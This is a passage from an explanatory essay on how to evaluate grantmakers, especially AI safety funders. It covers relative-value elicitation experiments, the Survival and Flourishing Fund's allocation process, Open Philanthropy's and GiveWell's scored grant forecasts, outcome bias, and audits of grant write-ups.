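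Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's comparisons along one chain of documents gave ratios of 2, 100 and 2, which implied that the top document was worth 400 times the bottom one. When asked to compare those two directly, Yagudin said 33 times. For one pair of documents, Leech's answers implied a ratio of 10 through one chain of comparisons and 50,000 through another, even though Leech had been trying to be consistent.

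By Moss's score, the other five researchers' answers were typically off by a factor of two to three, relative to each person's own fitted scale. Leech's were typically off by a factor of nine, but this fell to 2.4 when Moss removed four answers. An error of a factor of two or three hardly matters when one grant is worth a hundred times another, but it can easily reverse the order of two grants that differ by a factor of two. Moss advises raters not to aim for consistency, because an answer based on earlier answers repeats their errors, and the regression works best when errors are independent.

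Even with all six researchers' answers pooled, Moss's 95% interval for Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference item, a paper on how measures fail when people optimise for them. The question was part of the problem, because some participants didn't know whether "value" meant total or counterfactual value. The two may differ greatly for Shannon's paper, since somebody else might have invented information theory a few years later. Sempere had hoped to use the group's pooled view as a stand-in for the truth, which forecasters could then try to predict for new projects, but after seeing the answers wanted to improve the method first.

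### Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants

Sempere's next experiment, in September 2022, used real grants. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, which also contains the GovAI calculation, refers to nine grants but lists only eight, worth nearly $4 million together. The ninth is probably a grant to Michael Cohen and Dmitri Krasheninnikov, which appears only in the results. Four of the six participants had taken part in the March experiment. This time Sempere specified that they should estimate counterfactual value in hindsight, and asked for ranges instead of single numbers.

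The procedure had several steps:

1. Participants read a briefing on the grants, then compared pairs of them in the app.
2. They filled in a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and each reference grant with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.
3. They looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess.
4. About a month later, they discussed their disagreements for an hour.
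5. They estimated again, dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants.

One participant skipped the tree and another read notes of the discussion instead of attending.

In many cases, the same person's two 90% ranges for the same grant did not overlap. If 90% of the ranges made with each method had contained the true value, this could have happened at most one time in five, because two ranges that don't overlap can't both contain it. Either the participants were overconfident or they answered different questions under the two methods. Sempere doesn't remember making clear whether the ranges should cover a grant's actual value or only its expected value.

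After the discussion, the participants mostly agreed. Many attributed most of the value to a single grant, and they widely regarded several others as nearly worthless. They still disagreed about how much harm some grants might have done. Before the discussion, one participant had estimated that the GovAI grant, which received about 11% of the money on Sempere's list, accounted for 71% of the total value, 3.3 times as much as the next best grant.

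The exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including Sempere's own time. Sempere estimated that at this rate, the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could evaluate every grant that effective altruist funders made in a year, a guessed 300 to 1,000 grants. The estimate is probably low for grants in general, because Sempere had chosen participants who already knew something about the grants they evaluated.

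### What agreement is worth

Sempere regarded the convergence as a "weak and positive signal of accuracy", partly because of a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. Under the theorem, rational people who start from the same prior must agree if their current estimates are common knowledge among them, although the estimate they agree on can be wrong.

The participants also agreed less closely than it first appears. For one grant, three participants' final ranges were 0.1 to 1,000, 48 to 90, and −16 to 54. All six ranges overlap, but only between 48 and 54, and the widest would overlap with almost anything. The effect of the discussion is also hard to tell, because participants gave means before it and medians after it, and the two can differ as much as they did in the GovAI calculation.

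Some of the agreement may have come from the briefing, which included Sempere's own opinions of the grants. Some participants complained about this, while others found the opinions useful. Sempere wasn't very worried, reasoning that an accurate anchor does no harm. In a repeat of the experiment, though, Sempere would withhold the opinions until after the first estimates. The participants were also friends or colleagues whose judgement Sempere trusted, so they were likely to share some mistakes that discussion among them wouldn't reveal.

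Discussion can make a group of experts agree more but become less accurate. Suppose each of six experts makes an individual error, typically a factor of ten, and all six share a further error, typically a factor of about three. On a base-ten logarithmic scale, these are standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. If the experts estimate independently, the average of their estimates on this scale has a typical error of √(0.5² + 1²/6) ≈ 0.65, or a factor of about 4. If they all adopt the view of the most persuasive speaker, who knows no more than the others, the typical error is √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12, or a factor of 13, which is about three times as large.

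Deferring to one person can work if that person knows more. If the best-informed expert had an individual error of only a factor of two, that expert would do slightly better than the average of all six. The value of the discussion therefore depends on whether facts or status persuaded the participants, and readers can't tell which from the final numbers. Sempere suggests that a separate group estimate the same grants independently. An easier precaution, which commenters on the March experiment discussed, is to keep the estimates from before the discussion and use both sets.

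### Relative value functions and universal units

Comparing every pair of grants becomes impractical for large portfolios, since 300 grants make 44,850 pairs. A relative value function is code that takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. The modeller specifies only a few relationships between items, and the code calculates the rest.

The main advantage of a relative value function is that it accounts for uncertainty that two items share. Suppose one fellowship class is twice as large as another but otherwise identical, and nobody knows the value of either class to within a factor of 1,000. Someone who writes a separate range for each class and treats the ranges as independent will conclude that the smaller class has about a 41% chance of being worth more. A relative value function draws the unknown value of a fellow once and uses it for both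 classes, so it correctly returns a ratio of two.

It also lets people evaluate the grants they know. Two evaluators may disagree about whether policy work matters more than technical research, yet agree about which policy grants were best. Their separate lists can be combined into one scale if they share a few grants, but any error in judging those shared grants affects every comparison between the lists.

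Ratios can't reliably compare grants when some have no value or do harm. Grants worth −2 and −1 have the same ratio as grants worth 2 and 1, but the funder should have made neither of the first two. Sempere ran into a related problem in September 2022, when some participants gave negative values and he could not use the geometric mean. The code therefore has to keep both signed values as well as the ratio.

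Other evaluators still prefer a universal unit. *my cost effectiveness unit* (2026) rates AI safety donations in multiples of a 1% improvement in the expected value of the future per $5 billion. Its illustrative calculations, which use some placeholder inputs, give an extra dollar for AI safety nonprofits a score of 1 and a dollar for a congressional candidate who champions AI safety a score of 75. The real calculations rest on judgements about how much various intermediate goals improve the future, which the author cannot publish. One commenter pointed to the disagreements in Sempere's March experiment as a reason for people to compare such judgements.

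Even this author recommends narrower comparisons where possible, because the uncertainty that two estimates share then cancels out. Suppose each of two estimates is the product of four independent guesses, and each guess has a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the true value. If one donation looks 2.1 times as good as the other, it has a 75% chance of being better. If the estimates share two of their four guesses, the chance rises to about 83%.

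### A survey of exchange rates

For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods. The unit was one additional technical researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses, and most of the others came from people who had failed a comprehension question.

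The median respondent valued $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker at eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. The medians imply that a typical policy specialist is worth about 0.7 researchers, a journalist 1.2 and a technical academic 5. Improving American AI policy by 5 percentage points was valued at about 65 researchers, or $8.1 million.

One commenter found that last figure implausibly low, given the power of the US government. The blogger replied that influential think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy such an improvement. Another commenter thought "5%" was so poorly defined that any clarification would change the answer wildly. Weighting respondents by experience, or by how much the blogger trusted them, made little difference.

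The survey couldn't detect the contradictions that Sempere found. Respondents compared each item only with a common unit, never with another item, so no chain of answers could conflict with a direct comparison. The medians are consistent with one another because of this design, whether or not the respondents' views were consistent.

The researcher price is also hard to turn into a funding decision. A commenter estimated that $100,000 was four or five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS class. That comparison may overstate the return on funding another place, because the survey asked about an average graduate and the next person admitted may be weaker. Other organisations have often paid for that person's earlier training too.

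### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses relative values to distribute grants. It appoints a panel of "recommenders", and each one draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns allocating money, each to the applicant where they think the next dollar would do the most good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They discuss the results, revise their curves and run the algorithm again. Funders draw similar curves to decide how much to rely on each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts.

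Recommenders don't need to share a unit, because the algorithm only compares each person's numbers with one another. If one recommender multiplied all their numbers by 100, the allocation would stay the same. The procedure also favours applicants with one enthusiastic supporter. Suppose two recommenders have $50,000 each, and two applicants could each use $100,000 with no fall in value per dollar. One recommender scores the applicants 10 and 6, and the other scores them 0 and 6. Taking turns gives each applicant $50,000. Averaging the scores gives 5 and 6, so the second applicant would get everything. Funding projects that only a few recommenders favour may be sensible for a funder seeking hits, but the same rule can fund a project that every other recommender considers harmful.

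Since 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has also included a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In 2025, twelve human recommenders worked in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. Together with the simulated recommender, they recommended $34.33 million (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). About $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The source of support varied among the allocations.

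| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA (screening of DNA orders) | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| PIBBSS (AI safety research and fellowships) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI (AI safety research) | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
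| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

The simulated average supplied most of the money for FAR AI and GovAI, which suggests that several recommenders thought well of them but few ranked them first. A track may have given an applicant nothing because another track had already provided enough, so a zero doesn't show that its recommenders thought the applicant worthless. MIRI's funding is an especially poor guide to disagreement because two of its leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were among the six Main track recommenders, and in an earlier round the fund's rules barred recommenders from funding applicants where they had a conflict of interest.

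Recommenders can also distort the curves by entering only values they feel comfortable with. In that earlier round, they set the value of the first dollar, the amount of money the applicant could use, and the shape of the curve in between. Nobody entered values that differed by orders of magnitude, although the March experiment suggests that people like them may believe the differences are that large. Suppose one applicant's first dollar is worth 100 times another's, and for both, the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million. The weaker applicant should get nothing until the stronger one has $990,000. If the recommender cautiously enters a ratio of two, the weaker applicant starts receiving money once the stronger one has $500,000.

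The Survival and Flourishing Fund can also rerun the simulation with a larger budget. To advise other donors, it simulated distributing another $5 million and another $15 million (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). METR, which tests what AI models can do, would have received $220,000 of the smaller sum and $1.21 million of the larger. For 2026, the fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, with separate panels for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

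The fund lets recommenders publish their own inputs, so an evaluator could compare a recommender's curves with what the grantees went on to do. Somebody would still have to judge how much the results were worth, since no observable event can show whether a dollar for METR did twice as much good as a dollar for FAR AI.

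## Grantmakers' recorded forecasts and how they scored

Nobody can observe how much good a grant did, but many of the things a grantmaker expects from it are easy to check, such as whether the grantee will have hired two researchers by next summer. A funder that writes down probabilities for such events can later count how many happened, which tests at least part of its staff's judgement. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the organization began doing this in early 2016.

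Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, describes how it worked:

1. The staff member investigating a grant filled in an optional table in the internal write-up, giving a probability, an event and a date.
2. Once Open Philanthropy had approved the grant, the predictions went into a database.
3. When the grant came up for renewal, the investigator marked each prediction true, false or "not assessed". If there was no renewal, this happened after the predictions fell due.
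4. The database then showed investigators and teams how often their predictions had come true at each level of confidence.

Write-ups typically contained three to eight predictions. One prediction was a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another was an "[80% chance that] we will want to renew [this grant]".

Numbers make a grantmaker's expectations clearer. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it saw "a strong chance" of renewing the grant the next year, a phrase that could mean 60% or 95%. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the organisation's AI governance team, also argued that scoring predictions makes a funder somewhat more accountable when it can't measure its impact.

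### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If half of all stocks will rise next month, someone who gives every stock a 50% chance of rising is perfectly calibrated but can't make money from those forecasts. Picking stocks also takes resolution, the ability to separate the events that will happen from those that won't.

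The Brier score depends on both. It is the mean squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

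To separate calibration from resolution, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into groups with similar stated probabilities. Group k has nₖ forecasts with an average stated probability of pₖ, and a share oₖ of them come true. The share of all forecasts that come true is b. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

- miscalibration = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)²
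- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Suppose two grantmakers forecast the same 100 milestones, and half of the milestones happen. The first gives every milestone a 50% chance. The second gives 50 of them an 80% chance, and 40 of those happen, then gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of those happen. Both grantmakers are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a resolution of zero and a score of 0.25, while the second has a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09 and a score of 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

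### Open Philanthropy's results

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 of those true or false. Open Philanthropy published counts showing how the staff's confidence compared with the results.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| Over 10%, up to 20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
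| Over 20%, up to 30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| Over 30%, up to 40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Over 40%, up to 50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| Over 50%, up to 60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Over 60%, up to 70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| Over 70%, up to 80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Calibration was good overall. The main exception Prieto reported was overconfidence above 90%, based on only eight predictions. If each had a true probability of 95% and they were independent, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time, so some overconfidence is likely. Its size is uncertain, since the 90% interval for the true success rate, calculated by the method used in the report, runs from about 34% to 83%. Several of the eight predictions may also have concerned the same grant, which would weaken the evidence further.

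The overall Brier score was 0.217. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of workshop slides, breaks it down:

0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty) = 0.217

The uncertainty term is almost exactly 0.25 because 51% of the predictions came true. Miscalibration added 0.004 to the score, so perfect calibration would have improved it only to 0.213. That 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies (the square root of 0.004 is 0.063). Resolution was 15% of the maximum possible, 0.25. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave only forecasts of 68% or 32% would have got about the same Brier score as Open Philanthropy.

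Muehlhauser thought resolution was low because staff spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts. People can improve their calibration by learning the limits of their knowledge, but better resolution requires research into the particular grant. Calibration seems quick to learn. An article by Muehlhauser on the Coefficient Giving site cites the trainer Doug Hubbard's report that 80% of people become perfectly calibrated on trivia questions within a few hours. Prieto was unsure whether better resolution would be worth the extra time.

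A hits-based funder needs resolution more than calibration because it has to tell promising grants from the rest. The figure of 0.037 may understate how well Open Philanthropy did this. The database covered only approved grants, so the figure leaves out any success in recognising that a rejected project would fail. Investigators also chose their own questions, and if they mostly asked about things that could go either way, even a skilled forecaster would have shown little resolution.

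This also makes comparisons with other forecasters difficult. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, and the community forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, averaged 0.150 on yes-or-no questions. But they answered different questions and could update their forecasts as news arrived, while Open Philanthropy's staff made one forecast per question without updating it. According to Prieto's slides, the staff's predictions did not seem to be getting more accurate over time, although one aim of recording them had been to help staff improve.

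No later scoring of the organisation's grant forecasts appears to be public. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, evaluated AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from outsiders. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, said that the forecasting team would "occasionally publish insights" from its internal work, and gave the 2022 report as the example. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, but says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants. A new analysis would have plenty of data. In March 2022, 1,448 of the predictions were not yet due, and only 13% of all predictions looked four or more years ahead, so well over a thousand of the 1,448 must have fallen due by now.

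### GiveWell's results

GiveWell (2017) described recording its forecasts as an experiment and had not decided how often to revisit them. It followed up individual predictions over the years but did not collect them in one database until 2023. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants*, published in November 2024, reports on 198 grant-related forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023.

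GiveWell's researchers were mildly overconfident at both ends of the scale. Events they thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than they had forecast, and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. In the group between 10% and 20%, for example, the average forecast was 17% and 25% of the events happened. This is weak evidence by itself, because the 198 forecasts are split into ten groups averaging about 20 each, and chance could easily produce an eight-point gap in a group that size. Open Philanthropy's counts show a similar pattern in some of the same ranges, including 24% of events happening for forecasts between 10% and 20%, which makes the pattern a little more believable.

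GiveWell emphasised that both its own researchers and the organisations it funds were often too optimistic about how long things would take. It couldn't resolve some forecasts on time because they depended on analyses it hadn't done yet. For example, in January 2022 it made a grant for Dispensers for Safe Water, a programme run by the nonprofit Evidence Action, and gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate would put the programme at least 6 to 8 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. In April 2023, GiveWell didn't have enough new data to update the estimate, so it left the question open until it could do the analysis.

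Leaving forecasts open when results are late is reasonable if the aim is to learn about cost-effectiveness, but the score then doesn't reflect delays. If GiveWell had counted every late result as a failed forecast, its researchers would probably have looked more overconfident.

### How far to trust the scores

At Open Philanthropy, the person who wrote a prediction usually also scored it, because that person was the grantee's main contact. Prieto acknowledges that investigators may have scored ambiguous cases in their own favour without realising it. Marking a 70% forecast true instead of false improves its score from 0.49 to 0.09. About 61 such decisions, or 8% of the scored predictions, would account for Open Philanthropy's entire advantage over always forecasting 50%, which was 743 × (0.250 − 0.217) ≈ 24.5 points. There is no evidence that this happened, but nobody outside the organisation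 can rule it out.

The unscored predictions are less worrying. In March 2022, 487 were overdue, mainly because investigators waited to score a grant's predictions until it came up for renewal. Staff had marked another 115 as not assessed, because the wording was too vague, checking would have taken too long, a condition in the prediction was never met, or the grant never happened. The overdue predictions are not a random sample, and grants that might be renewed are probably more successful than average. But their scores would have to average about 0.30, clearly worse than predicting 50% every time, to bring the whole record down to chance.

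Investigators could also have improved their scores by choosing easy questions. The published counts suggest that they rarely chose near-certainties, since only 52 of the 743 forecasts were above 90% or at 10% or below. Question choice more plausibly explains another of Prieto's findings, that forecasts about the distant future were roughly as accurate as those about the near future. About half the forecasts covered periods of no more than two years, and about three quarters covered less than three. Investigators may have attempted long-range forecasts only when the questions seemed manageable.

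Other platforms provide some support for this. In the Good Judgment Project, where other people set the questions, accuracy fell as the time horizon grew. On PredictionBook, where users choose their own questions, long-range forecasts scored better. The number of years can also be a poor measure of difficulty. If a research project starts a year late, the forecaster waits longer to learn what it discovers, but the discovery is no harder to predict. So the finding is weak evidence about whether grantmakers can foresee the state of AI in 15 years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to score.

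Investigators could also have inflated their forecasts to help a grant win approval, since the table of predictions was part of the document recommending it. If they had done this routinely, events would have happened less often than forecast. But 65% of the predictions given a probability between 50% and 70% came true, so widespread inflation looks unlikely, unless generous scoring concealed it.

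One possible reason for this honesty is that little depended on the scores. Prieto noted that some colleagues saw limited value in writing predictions, partly because the predictions had little connection with decisions. But Prieto was also "very scared of Goodhart's Law", the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it. If promotions or budgets depended on Brier scores, staff would have a reason to improve their scores artificially, and they could do so because they chose and scored their own questions.

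### Accurate forecasts about grants that achieve nothing

A fund's forecasts can score well even if all the research it funds is worthless, because the forecasts may not be about the research's value. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants and records two forecasts for each: an 80% chance that the grantee will hire a researcher within a year, and a 60% chance that the fund will renew the grant. If 80 grantees hire someone within the year and the fund renews 60 grants, its staff are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than Open Philanthropy's.

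Renewal is an especially poor measure of success, because the person forecasting it can often influence it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its main research agenda. Open Philanthropy still expected to renew the grant after a year, because it thought most of its open questions would take longer to answer and that recurring support would help MIRI plan. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) reports that it did renew, with $3.75 million over three years. A numerical forecast of renewal would have scored well whether or not the research was good.

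An early forecast about a large AI safety grant has the same problem. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explains the decision to give $5,555,550 over five years to a new research centre led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The funder predicted a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The grant supplied an average of $1.1 million a year, more than half of the spending target. Reputation is better evidence of the quality of the work, but a well-regarded centre can still have no effect on the risk from AI.

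Brier scores also give every question the same weight. Prieto points out in the slides that an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. For a portfolio that depends on hits, equal weighting can hide most of what matters. Suppose one of 50 grants turns out to be a hit. One grantmaker gave all 50 a 2% chance of being a hit. Another gave five of them a 20% chance, including the one that succeeded, and the other 45 a 0% chance. If the grants were of equal size, the second grantmaker could have funded only those five and got the same hit for a tenth of the money. Yet their Brier scores, 0.0196 and 0.0160, differ by less than 0.004.

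### Better questions and outside scorers

A funder could learn more by forecasting results that are closer to its goals. One prediction that Prieto quotes gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years. The test would be stronger if the funder named several experts in advance and didn't tell them what the investigator had predicted. The funder could also forecast early indicators, such as whether other researchers build on the work, as long as they predict something that matters.

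Grantmakers could also forecast which grants will rank highest. For a portfolio of 50 grants, investigators could state the probability that each will be among the five best in a later review. The probabilities must add up to five, so an investigator who can't tell the grants apart has to give each one 10%. These forecasts would test investigators' ability to pick winners, although the results would depend on the quality of the review.

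Forecasts can also provide some evidence about counterfactuals. Before deciding on an application, an investigator could record the chance that the project would go ahead without the grant. The funder can check this forecast only for projects it rejects. If those projects go ahead much more often than investigators forecast, their forecasts for funded projects are probably too low as well. Prieto also wondered whether grant investigators should spend less time on individual grants and more on broad questions of strategy. When dozens of grants depend on one view of how AI will develop, a forecast that tests this view may be more useful than another hundred forecasts about hiring.

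Outsiders could write the questions, make their own forecasts or score the results. Prieto saw obstacles to this at Open Philanthropy. Much of the information is confidential, outsiders would need a lot of background from busy grant investigators, and persistent requests for information might damage relationships with grantees.

GiveWell publishes its forecasts on its grant pages, so confidentiality is less of a problem. In 2024 it began posting some of its questions on Metaculus, where anyone could make a forecast. One question was whether a study of free eyeglasses in Kenya and India would find an increase in household consumption, which is much closer to the grant's purpose than a question about staffing. Metaculus' *Forecast With GiveWell* offered $3,500 in prizes for comments, judged on qualities such as clarity and reasoning. GiveWell said the winning comments included new kinds of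 information and criticism of its approach, so it got useful advice years before most of the questions could be resolved. GiveWell also planned to analyse its forecasts every year and to compare past grants with its original expectations, which is a more direct check on the grants' value.

AI models might provide a cheap second opinion. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that as of May 2026 professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots, though the bots were steadily improving. A model running inside a funder's own systems could read the confidential write-up and make a forecast before seeing the investigator's. The funder could then find out whether its staff know anything about their grants that a careful reader of the paperwork doesn't.

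Checking for generous scoring would be simpler. A funder could give an outsider the evidence for 50 randomly chosen predictions and ask them to score each one independently. If investigators had wrongly scored 8% of their predictions, enough to explain Open Philanthropy's entire advantage over chance, the sample would have about a 98% chance of including at least one wrongly scored prediction.

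## Judging a grant decision by its reasoning

A grantmaker's forecasts can show whether the grantmaker foresees events, but not whether those events justified the money. To judge that, a reviewer has to read the case for the grant as it stood at approval. Reviewers can do this straight away for any grant, whether or not it becomes a hit.

Reasoning can therefore provide evidence faster than results. For the two funders compared at the start, it would take about 590 grants for hits to provide ten-to-one evidence of which is stronger. If a reviewer instead judged 60% of the stronger funder's write-ups sound and 50% of the weaker funder's, about 115 write-ups would provide equally strong evidence. This calculation assumes that funders who reason better also choose better grants, which is plausible but hard to check.

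### Outcome bias

It is difficult to judge a decision fairly once you know how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested this by giving people all the information the decision-maker had, plus the outcome. In the first of five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated his doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points.

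*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77. The original gaps were 0.53 and 0.21, but the students in 1988 saw both outcomes and often remembered their earlier answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Only 44 people in the new study thought the outcome shouldn't count. Even they rated the successful decision higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

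Another of the 1988 experiments resembles a donor's choice of grantmaker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose card gambles for both of them, then described two choices the classmate had made. If the classmate had won both times, 18 students became more willing to delegate and one became less willing. If the classmate had lost both times, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. Yet some of the losing classmates had made better choices than their winning counterparts. These losing classmates gave up on an unknown deck after it produced a losing card, while their winning counterparts gave up on one that had just produced a winning card.

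People also judge decisions by what would have happened otherwise. In a third experiment, students gave lower ratings to someone who turned down a gamble if the gamble would have paid off. A funder can expect to be judged the same way when a project it rejected succeeds with another funder's money.

Grantmakers who expect to be judged by results may change how they work. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, and suggest that these people are anticipating outcome bias. Raising a grant's chance of success from 2% to 4% adds as much expected value as raising an equally valuable grant's chance from 90% to 92%. But the first grant will probably still fail, and the grantmaker will have to explain the failure.

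Outcomes can still be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that using them is often reasonable when the evaluator knows much less than the decision-maker did, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Donors are usually in that position, and they have to infer less from results when a funder writes down more of its reasoning.

### Auditing one LTFF write-up

In an audit of reasoning, someone who took no part in the decision compares the written case with a list of what a good case should contain. The LTFF's April 2019 write-ups suit such an audit because many of them include the fund's doubts. The fund recommended $923,150 in grants that round, and the member keenest on each grant usually wrote the explanation. The fund recommended giving Metaculus, the forecasting platform, only part of the $150,000 it had asked for.

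| Check | What the auditor looks for | What the Metaculus write-up contains |
|---|---|---|
| Path to impact | Steps from the money to the benefit, specific enough to turn out wrong | Metaculus hires a dedicated leader and becomes better at forecasting important events and training forecasters. There is little on how the forecasts would change decisions. |
| Strongest objection | The best case against the grant, with a reply | Nobody works on the project full-time, which the new hire would fix. Metaculus also competes with the better-resourced Good Judgment Project, and this objection has no reply. |
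| Base rate | How often similar projects succeed | An impression that such projects do much better with one dedicated leader, without examples or figures |
| Size of the upside | A rough value for success | No estimate |
| What would change the decision | Evidence that would raise, reduce or cancel the grant | A competent full-time leader might justify the full amount. Nothing is listed that would rule out funding. |

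The write-up explains the fund's doubts better than its hopes. A reader can see why the fund held back some of the money, and can check later whether Metaculus found its leader. But a main purpose of the grant was to help Metaculus hire that leader, and the fund withheld full funding until Metaculus found one. Paying in stages may have been sensible, but the fund member didn't explain whether the smaller sum was enough to make the hire. The write-up also leaves out the grant's potential upside, which is a bigger gap in the case for a speculative grant.

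Other write-ups from the same round contain less for an auditor to assess. For three independent AI safety researchers, a fund member gave mostly the same two reasons: their research directions were promising, and the fund member had learned a lot from talking to them. The fund member disclosed having co-founded a company with one of the three. The grants may have been excellent, but the write-ups contain no objections to them.

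The write-up for a PhD student's work on limiting the side effects of AI systems does much better on the last check. The fund member who recommended the grant doubted that this line of research would solve the core problems, but admired how the student worked and knew other researchers who were excited about the results. Without their endorsement, the member would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none. An auditor would want to know who those researchers were and what they had said.

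### Open Philanthropy's criteria

Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy partly overlaps and partly conflicts with this checklist. The essay recommends asking how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, which covers much of the path to impact and the upside. It also warns that being "truly overconfident and underinformed" would be extremely detrimental. But Karnofsky thought some principles sound for most decisions were wrong for hits-based giving. He didn't require strong evidence or a high chance of success, and he didn't expect Open Philanthropy to be able to justify its grants fully in writing. Later that year, he explained in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) that the organisation deliberately gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers.

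An audit can allow for thin evidence and a missing base rate, since admitting that the evidence is thin isn't bad reasoning and a truly new kind of project may have no base rate. The auditor can still expect the grantmaker to know the strongest objection to the project and to have a reason for funding it anyway. A funder that doesn't write down even these will find it hard to defend its judgement when most of its grants fail.

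### Whether reviewers agree about quality

An audit is much less useful if its verdict depends on who carries it out. The closest evidence on this comes from peer review of research grants, although those reviewers judge the applicant's proposal rather than the funder's reasons.

In a 2018 study, Pier and colleagues recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process by having 43 reviewers score and write critiques of 25 real applications. The reviewers didn't agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their critiques. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The estimated reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was zero (95% interval 0 to 0.14).

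The choice of applications explains much of this result. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, pointed out that the NIH had funded all 25, so they came from roughly the top 18%. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications covering the full range of quality, the reliability of one review was 0.34. If r is the reliability of one review, the reliability of an average of n reviews is

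nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

so three reviews together reach 0.61. When Erosheva and colleagues looked only at the best two thirds of the sample, the estimate fell to zero again.

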